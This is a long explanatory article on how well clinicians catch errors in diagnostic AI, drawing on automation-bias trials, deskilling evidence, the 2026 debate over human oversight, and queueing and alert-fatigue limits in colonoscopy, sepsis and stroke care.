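|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, although the very experienced mammogram readers still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. The aneurysm percentages come from only 30 readings each, so it could be luck that the most experienced readers appeared unaffected.

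The mammogram figures compare right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice, so some of the errors radiologists made after wrong suggestions might have happened anyway. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the system was simulated and was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Clinicians would probably stop trusting a real product that failed that often, but they might be less alert to one that fails once in 200 cases. It's therefore hard to say whether they would catch a larger or smaller share of wrong recommendations in practice.

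Wrong computer advice misled clinicians before neural networks reached clinics. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work on computer-aided detection, in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers that they had read correctly without help. It also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate under either label, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

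Advice from large language models gives similar results. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the investigators had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

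Physicians in the control group, who had sound AI advice in all six cases, scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those given faulty advice in three of the six scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The control group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the other group's in 76.1%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. However, part of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help, because the control group had good AI advice rather than none.

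Clinicians who distrust a wrong recommendation may still accept it. In a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, though they rated them as less trustworthy than the right ones. The study contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. A nurse reading a short written case may have less to check the advice against than a dermatologist looking at a skin image.

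There is less evidence from ordinary clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, which tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who hadn't. The classifier did little better than chance, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the assessments wholesale. The test can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

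### When the network makes its own errors

In a study, an investigator can attach bad advice to an easy case, but a real network is more likely to fail on a hard one, where the clinician may fail too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial that shows how much this can matter. Pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without PulmoFoundation, a network trained on microscope slides of the lung.

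The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists working with it gave the right diagnosis in 26 of those. This catch rate of 22% is close to that of the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, but the cause looks different. In 93 of the 120 readings, the pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the model, but in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without it. Most of the missed errors came from cases that were difficult for both the model and the pathologists, so training the pathologists to be more sceptical would have helped little.

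In the other 12 readings, the pathologists were right without the model and wrong with it. They were right without it in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they lost at least three in ten of those correct answers. Across the whole trial, the pathologists corrected 477 errors with the model's help and made 32 new ones. Some of these changes are presumably the normal variation when a person reads the same slide twice.

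*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 reader study, reports similar results. Clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 initial errors and replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct initial diagnosis, so automation bias can't explain most of the losses.

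In the other 13 losses, the clinician was right and the AI disagreed. The study's counts imply that clinicians in this position gave up the right answer 28% to 41% of the time. Together with the lung trial, this suggests that clinicians who are right when the network is wrong abandon the right answer about one time in three. Each estimate is based on about a dozen lost answers, so it could easily be quite inaccurate.

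Clinicians in the ear study also overrode the AI 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. Specialist professors were right in 11 of their 26 overrides and senior residents in 14 of 30, which leaves junior residents with 8 of 48. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the 71 overrides that ended in a wrong diagnosis, but many of them probably replaced a correct one.

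Studies that test only whether clinicians resist bad advice miss these cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies. It also found that clinicians dismissed alerts and lost trust after seeing an error, even when the system was performing within its expected range.

### Does it help to read the case first?

A clinician who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the network's output, as with PAPNET, should be harder to sway than one who sees the output first.

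One reason to expect a benefit is that software can change how people search. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an eye-tracking experiment in which people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes over a shorter distance when detection software was running. A person who searches less of the picture is less likely to find what the software missed, which is how a catch rate could fall from 80% to 30%.

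The AI's output can still influence clinicians who commit to a diagnosis before seeing it. In the ear study, clinicians recorded a diagnosis first, and when the AI disagreed, they switched 79% of the time. Switching usually helped, since 96% of the diagnoses they accepted from the AI were right, but some clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis they had already recorded.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this pull with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. They worked alone at first and repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. A common measure for such experiments is the weight of advice,

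$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, according to earlier work that Rosbach and colleagues cite, and general practitioners judging cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way. In their own experiment, which used a related statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's initial one. Its influence grew when the experts had to hurry.

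Rosbach and colleagues found that AI help made the experts more accurate overall, but that wrong advice overturned a correct first assessment in 7% of cases, in line with the 6–11% that earlier work found in other specialties. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the worse-looking mammogram figures, because those include every wrong reading, while the 7% leaves out experts who were wrong alone and stayed wrong when the AI agreed with them.

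A clinician can also change their confidence without changing the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Those who changed the grade gave mixed reasons, and some said the output had helped them notice something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. They may have felt more confident because of the output without looking at the image again.

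Each of these experiments used only one reading order, and their tasks and readers differed, so they can't show how much the order itself matters. A direct test would give clinicians the same cases in randomly assigned reading orders. The case for having clinicians decide before they see the AI result currently rests more on letting a hospital measure how the result changes their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count the right answers that become wrong as well as the improvements. However, the clinician then has to do a full reading every time, which loses most of the labour the network could save. No reading order helps with a case that is too hard for both the clinician and the network.

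### Do explanations help clinicians spot errors?

If clinicians could see why a network reached its conclusion, they might notice when the reason was bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US. The participants were given case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time.

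Each participant then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the investigators had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw explanations, shown as highlights on the image. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The explanations seemed to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

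According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlights showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To recognise the bias, a clinician who sees a coloured patch over a rib has to work out that the patch shows what drove the prediction, that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, and that the prediction therefore deserves less weight. Apparently few did. The experiment tested only highlights on images, so it doesn't rule out that other kinds of explanation could help.

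Explanations add little in ordinary use too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlights. The gain from adding highlights wasn't statistically significant. Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. Highlights that clinicians have to interpret may just give them more to verify.

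A plain warning worked better in a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It closely followed the design of the Pakistani trial, with 72 physicians, six cases and deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Each recommendation's score was the average of ratings by three other language models, so the physicians were partly relying on a second machine check. How well that check works in practice depends on whether those models make the same mistakes as the one they are rating.

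### Loss of skill

Catching errors takes skill, and a clinician who always has help may lose some of it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced AI detection software in late 2021, and doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

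The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

If the software overlooks a growth, only the doctor's own search can find it, and that search may now be worse. But three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and other explanations are possible. Zhou, who reviewed the study, points out that the patients before and after differed, that adjusting for known differences may not have removed the problem, and that Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope. Doctors find fewer growths when they withdraw it too quickly. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after),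 so any growths the doctors missed may have been mostly minor.

Overall detection can improve even if doctors get worse at finding adenomas without the software. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that such trials might exaggerate the benefit if the doctors had already become worse at working alone. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had used the software before. At Zhou's hospital, a trial of a different product showed no significant difference, and the unit stopped using it.

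Some specialists doubt that skill declines. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that endoscopists learn from working with the software. Both effects could be real. A prompt might teach doctors something when it shows them a growth they overlooked, but it might not if it arrives before they've looked. The Polish study is observational and covers one procedure, so it doesn't establish that diagnostic AI in general makes doctors worse, but it is a reason to measure clinicians' unaided performance regularly.

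### The 2026 dispute over the clinician in the loop

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warned that clinicians' vigilance is an unreliable way to keep AI safe and suggested designing systems to support it. In 2026 the argument spread through the leading medical journals, with some critics saying that human review is too weak for the responsibility placed on it and others that it will soon do harm.

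In the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who become the final guarantors of systems whose workings they can't see. *Who's really in the loop* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues went further in The Lancet in June, calling human oversight "symbolic reassurance". Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning an algorithm, and that a lone reviewer looking at single cases can't see when an algorithm harms some groups more than others. They want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and they want liability to move towards the organisations that build and deploy them.

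If a network misses 10% of cancers in one group of patients and 20% in another, no single case looks unusual. Even an excellent reviewer could notice the difference only by comparing many cases.

In npj Digital Medicine, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out the four conditions for oversight listed earlier, which imply that a hospital can improve the check instead of giving up on it. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they want hospitals to build in these conditions from procurement until they retire the system, so that safety doesn't depend on individual vigilance. That would help with automation bias and wrongful overrides. It would do much less for cases that are hard for both the model and the clinician, since a pathologist with time, authority and full knowledge of the model may still be unable to diagnose the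 slide.

Price, a law professor, draws a different conclusion from the same weaknesses. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he proposes that hospitals give clinicians clear and limited checking duties for now, while regulators start testing how systems perform with minimal clinician oversight. Such tests would at least show how much of a product's claimed safety depends on the person checking it.

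In August, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in JAMA that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, with or without AI, in what they call cognitive medical functions, such as taking a history or making a diagnosis. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care*, claims that people who stay in the loop to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse. The essay is more about language models than image-reading networks, but its reasoning could apply to both.

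*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that pairing people with AI improved results where people alone were better than the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone where the AI was better. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The essay blames loss of skill and people's tendency to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. It says this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

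*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Those with access left most of that advantage unused, which may have been because they were inexperienced with the model. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced system before, and that the tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

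The American Medical Association rejected the JAMA essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). That may be true, but it doesn't rebut the claim that a physician's corrections make the diagnosis worse.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that the studies behind the essay mostly measure steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and often use simulated patients. Doing better on such measures doesn't always help patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed. The model was assisting clinicians, so the result is also a reason for caution about combining clinicians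 and models.

Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies found physicians matching or beating AI. Two of the four also have a commercial interest. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. That's a reason to check their reading of the evidence, though it doesn't make the meta-analysis wrong.

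There is good evidence that clinicians do better with a network than without one. In both the lung and ear studies, using one corrected far more errors than it introduced. In the 2026 study *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. But these studies compare clinicians with and without AI, so they don't answer the JAMA essay's question of whether a clinician adds anything to the AI.

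In the ear study, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they ended up with the correct diagnosis in 412 of them. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been correct in between 379 and 450, depending on how often the AI was right in the 71 cases where clinicians overrode it and ended up with a wrong diagnosis. If it was right in more than 33 of those, always following it would have produced more correct diagnoses.

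The margin is much narrower in the lung trial, where the model was right in 5,144 readings. The pathologists caught 26 of its errors, so they did better than the model alone only if they overrode fewer than 26 of its right answers, or about one in 200. This count treats all errors as equal. A clinician who makes slightly more mistakes than the network could still be worth having if the errors they catch would have been fatal.

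## Why is there often no time for a full check?

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had about 12 minutes for each case, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. Clinicians at work often have far less time. They may have to decide before a review can finish, or cases may arrive faster than the reviewer can read them. Even a reviewer with enough time may stop looking carefully after hours of correct output. These problems come from the reviewer's limits, so they remain even when the model is locked.

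### How long does a case wait for its reviewer?

A three-minute review can miss a deadline an hour away if the reviewer is busy with other cases. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how easily this happens. Suppose one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. The cases arrive at random, averaging $\lambda$ an hour. Review times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution), and a reviewer who always had a case waiting would finish $\mu$ an hour. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, a study from the FDA, use this as their baseline model of a radiologist. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

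$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If a review takes 3 minutes on average, $\mu$ is 20 an hour. At 15 cases an hour, $W$ is 12 minutes, of which 9 are spent waiting. If the workload rises by about a quarter, to 19 cases an hour, $W$ increases fivefold to 60 minutes, of which 57 are spent waiting.

The reviewer in the busier clinic is idle 5% of the time, but can't use those minutes to review cases that haven't arrived yet. When several cases arrive together, a queue forms, and the reviewer has little spare time to clear it. If each case took 12 seconds longer, the 19 cases arriving each hour would take 60.8 minutes to review, and the queue would keep growing for as long as cases arrived at that rate.

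A second reviewer would cut the average from 60 minutes to about 4, but both reviewers would be idle more than half the time. A hospital that wants prompt reviews has to pay for that idle time. In practice, hospitals usually give the reviews to clinicians who have plenty of other work. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins calls AI guidance "just one more thing for physicians to consider" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*.

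These delays matter when treatment has a deadline, as it does for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend antimicrobial drugs ideally within an hour of recognition if sepsis is probable or the patient may be in shock, though they rate the evidence for this as very low in certainty. The review takes 12 minutes in the quieter clinic but a full hour on average in the busier one, where about 37% of cases take longer than that. If sepsis is only possible and there's no shock, the guidelines allow up to three hours, and only about 5% of reviews in the busier clinic would take longer.

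The model leaves out a lot. Patients arrive in bunches at certain times of day, and colleagues interrupt reviewers. Reviewers also speed up when the list gets long, which shortens the wait but leaves less time for each review.

For some tasks, adding staff would not help. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a textbook for regulatory specialists, gives the example of a robot for eye surgery. A surgeon may not sense or decide quickly enough to correct the robot safely, so the chapter suggests that immediate human control could be the less safe option. The FDA's rule on time-critical software addresses a less extreme version of this problem.

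### What happens to attention over a long shift?

Even a reviewer who has enough time may stop checking carefully when errors are rare. The lung model described earlier was wrong in about one reading in 44, so someone checking 15 readings an hour would come across an error roughly every three hours. If the model were wrong once in 200 readings, the average gap would be 13 hours, longer than most shifts.

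People get worse at spotting rare events during a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. RAPS compares the reviewer to the driver of a partly automated car, who might cover 100,000 km before the car makes a serious mistake and by then has stopped paying enough attention to take over. The comparison is only an illustration, so a hospital can't use it to work out after how many hours a radiologist's checks get worse.

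Alert fatigue has the opposite cause. Staff who receive many false alarms start to ignore alarms, including the true ones. Both problems can affect the same reviewer. In the example with 10,000 patients, a reviewer would learn that a "clear" is almost always right and a flag is usually wrong. Someone who approved every "clear" without opening the case would be right 99.9% of the time but miss all 10 patients the network missed.

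Reminding people to stay alert doesn't change those proportions. A reviewer who skips a check usually saves time and harms no one, which makes the habit hard to break.

### Colonoscopy: checking marks on live video

During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the colon and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. Detection software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that might be a polyp (a growth on the lining). The endoscopist glances at the box and either ignores it or stops to look more closely, perhaps washing the spot or viewing it from another angle. If the spot is a polyp, the endoscopist can usually remove it immediately.

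Polyp-detection software is fast enough to use in real time. In *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* (2025), which used recorded video, the software marked polyps with a box a median of 0.48 seconds after they first appeared. Endoscopists who pressed a key when they saw a polyp took a median of 2.20 seconds.

Most false marks are also quick to dismiss. Hassan and colleagues counted 27.3 false marks per colonoscopy, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening*. Only 5.7% of these needed a further look, which took 4.8 seconds each. The total was 7 to 8 seconds per patient, or about 1% of the time spent withdrawing the camera. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* gives nearly the same figures for the product GI Genius, but these probably come from the same study and so don't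 independently confirm the result. Counts from other studies are hard to compare because researchers define a false mark in different ways, as Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* cites a 2023 survey in which more than 80% of gastroenterologists were concerned about excessive false alerts from one product. Even an alert that adds no measurable time can draw the eye, and the typical cause, a bubble or a bit of faeces, becomes tedious with repetition. Doctors also raise false alarms, though. In a study of still images, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists*, found that the software raised no more than the doctors did.

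Live review works fairly well for spots the software marks. The endoscopist inspects the tissue, which is better evidence than any explanation the software could display. If the answer isn't obvious, the endoscopist can look for a few more seconds.

The parts of the lining that the system leaves unmarked are harder to check. At 25 frames a second, ten minutes of video contains 15,000 frames, and nobody can go back over every frame without a box. The endoscopist looks for unmarked polyps, but has to do so as the camera moves. According to *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, doctors may miss 24–27% of adenomas during colonoscopy, and missed adenomas contribute to cancers that appear before the next scheduled examination.

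A colleague could watch the recording the next day without time pressure, but if they found a missed polyp, the patient would need a second colonoscopy to remove it. To avoid this, the polyp should be found before the camera moves on. That depends on how well the endoscopist searches, a skill that the Polish study suggests may weaken when software is always available.

### Sepsis: alerts that compete for staff

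Sepsis software usually runs in the background of a hospital's electronic records. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and an alert appears if the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital. A nurse or doctor then has to look at the patient and the recent results, decide whether infection is likely, and order tests or treatment. The first version of the model used a form of regression and the second uses decision trees, rather than neural networks, but staff would face the same task if a neural network produced the score.

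The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, did badly in independent testing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 27,697 patients through 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a patient with the disease a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers considered the billing codes Epic had used to identify sepsis too imprecise to show when a patient became ill.

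The number of alerts can also rise quickly. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using the same alert threshold throughout. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan turned its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The count doesn't show whether the extra alerts were correct. Many may have been, because the remaining patients were sicker on average, but nurses still had to answer them during the pandemic.

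Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was in use at 731 hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The median warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the site.

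The investigators consider that enough time to reassess a patient and order tests, and for a single alert it usually is, although at the site with the shortest warnings a quarter of them came 42 minutes or less beforehand. The bigger difficulty is the number of alerts, because staff would have to check 21 to 35 for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. At 3 minutes per alert, that is 63 to 105 minutes of checking for each useful warning, by nurses who are also giving drugs and answering call bells.

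Hospitals can mute further alerts for a patient for several hours after the first, which reduces the work but may hide the alert that matters. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined this using 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model ran silently, so its scores didn't affect treatment. Judged by each patient's highest score, it had an AUC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for every true one. Judged hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse would experience, it had an AUC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which mutes the later, useful one. They tested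 the general version of the model, and a version tuned to the hospitals' own patients would probably have done better.

Staff also effectively mute alerts by not responding to them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this as much to fatigue and workload as to the model. It adds that the model's measured performance fell sharply when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. An alert about a patient the doctor is already treating takes time without giving any warning.

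TREWS, a rival system from Johns Hopkins, got a better response. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts across 469,419 hospital visits and that clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of them. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. At clinicians' request, one version waited for a sign of organ trouble before alerting. Waiting presumably avoids some false alarms, but it also leaves less time for treatment.

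Clinicians recorded an evaluation within an hour for only 53% of TREWS sepsis alerts, and within three hours for 73%. Some may have started treatment before filling in the form, so the true response was probably faster. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* says that TREWS reduced deaths from sepsis, shortened organ failure and led to earlier antibiotics. The main evidence, published by Adams and colleagues in 2022, is a cohort study, not a randomised trial, so patients whose alerts were answered promptly may differ from the rest in ways that also affect survival, such as having more obvious symptoms or being on a less crowded ward.

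Some randomised evidence suggests that alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial at one centre in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. Only 3 of the 11 studies in the review measured care or patient outcomes after a system went live.

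In all these systems, staff review the alerts, but patients whose scores stay below the threshold get no check beyond ordinary care. At the 60% setting, the second Epic model misses four in ten sepsis cases in testing. A delay can be fatal, and about one in ten of the sepsis patients in the 2026 validation died in hospital. But giving antibiotics to everyone the model flagged, without review, would treat roughly three to seven patients without sepsis for every patient with it.

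### Stroke: reviewing while the clock runs

Some strokes happen because a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. A specialist can often remove the clot with a device passed up through an artery in the groin. This procedure, called thrombectomy, works better the sooner it starts. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a target of less than 90 minutes from the patient's arrival to the use of the device.

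Stroke software doesn't make anyone wait for a review. The scanner sends its images to a neural network, which looks for a blocked artery. If it finds one, the stroke team gets an alert by phone, and a specialist can open the images in the app to check. The usual reading of the scan still goes ahead. The alert only affects who looks at the scan and when, and doctors still decide whether to operate.

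*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested one such product, from Viz.ai, at four hospitals in the Houston area. The alerts were switched on at one hospital at a time, in a mostly random order, to reduce the chance of mistaking a general improvement in stroke care for an effect of the software. Sending and analysing the images took under 5 minutes on average. Among 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 11.2 minutes. If every alert had to pass through the quieter of the two queues above before reaching the specialist, the 12-minute delay would cancel the whole gain.

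The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it couldn't measure how many false alerts the specialists dismissed or how many blocked arteries everyone missed. The app also gave the team a shared message thread and images on their phones, which may account for some of the 11 minutes saved. The share of patients who could live independently afterwards didn't change. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but an 11-minute saving seems too small to explain the drop, so other differences between the groups probably contributed.

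*Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 12 studies and 15,595 patients, also found faster treatment with the software. But Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that most earlier studies of such software compared a single hospital before and after it adopted the software, and the hospital may have been speeding up its stroke care in other ways during that time.

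A scan that produces no alert still gets the usual reading, but nothing prompts a doctor to read it sooner. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues, 2022) tested the product on blockages in two places, the internal carotid artery and the first part of the middle cerebral artery. About a third of the patients in the Houston trial had a blockage somewhere else. A doctor who is reassured by the lack of an alert could therefore be mistaken even when the software is working as designed.

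Other triage software reorders the radiologist's list, which can make some patients wait longer. Suppose the software flags 10% of cases in the same one-reviewer queue and the reviewer drops everything else to read them. Average times from arrival to the end of the review would then be:

| Cases per hour | No triage | Flagged cases | All other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 13 minutes |
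| 19 | 60 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 66 minutes |

Triage software changes the order of the reviewer's work but not the amount, so the average wait across all patients stays the same. Flagged patients' waits shorten most when the clinic is busy, which fits Thompson and colleagues' finding that triage software helps most in busy, short-staffed departments. Other patients' waits also lengthen most in those departments.

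That trade is fair if the other patients can wait, but some can't. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), also from the FDA, simulated a radiologist reading brain scans for several urgent conditions. Software that flagged one condition could substantially delay the diagnosis of another that it didn't look for, such as a bleed around the brain. When software flagged several conditions, ranking them by urgency generally saved more time for patients with the top-ranked condition but made those further down wait longer. The simulations used a single radiologist to show the largest likely gains and losses, so a well-staffed department should see smaller effects.

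### Isn't a quick look enough?

A busy clinician might reasonably prefer a glance at every case to a careful review that arrives too late. Suppose a full 3-minute check catches 80% of the software's errors, a 90-second look catches 30%, and the decision is due 30 minutes after the case arrives. At 19 cases an hour, only 39% of full checks would finish in time, so they would catch about 31% of errors before the deadline. Nearly all the quick looks would finish in time and catch 30%, so full checks would have almost no advantage. At 15 cases an hour, 92% of full checks would finish in time, catching about 73% of all errors, and rushing would be a bad mistake.

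The 30% figure is invented, and the real one depends on what kind of error the software makes. An expert can spot an error at a glance if it is visible in the output, such as a box drawn around a bubble or a stroke alert on a scan blurred by movement. Colonoscopy software makes many errors of this kind, so endoscopists can dismiss most false marks without losing time.

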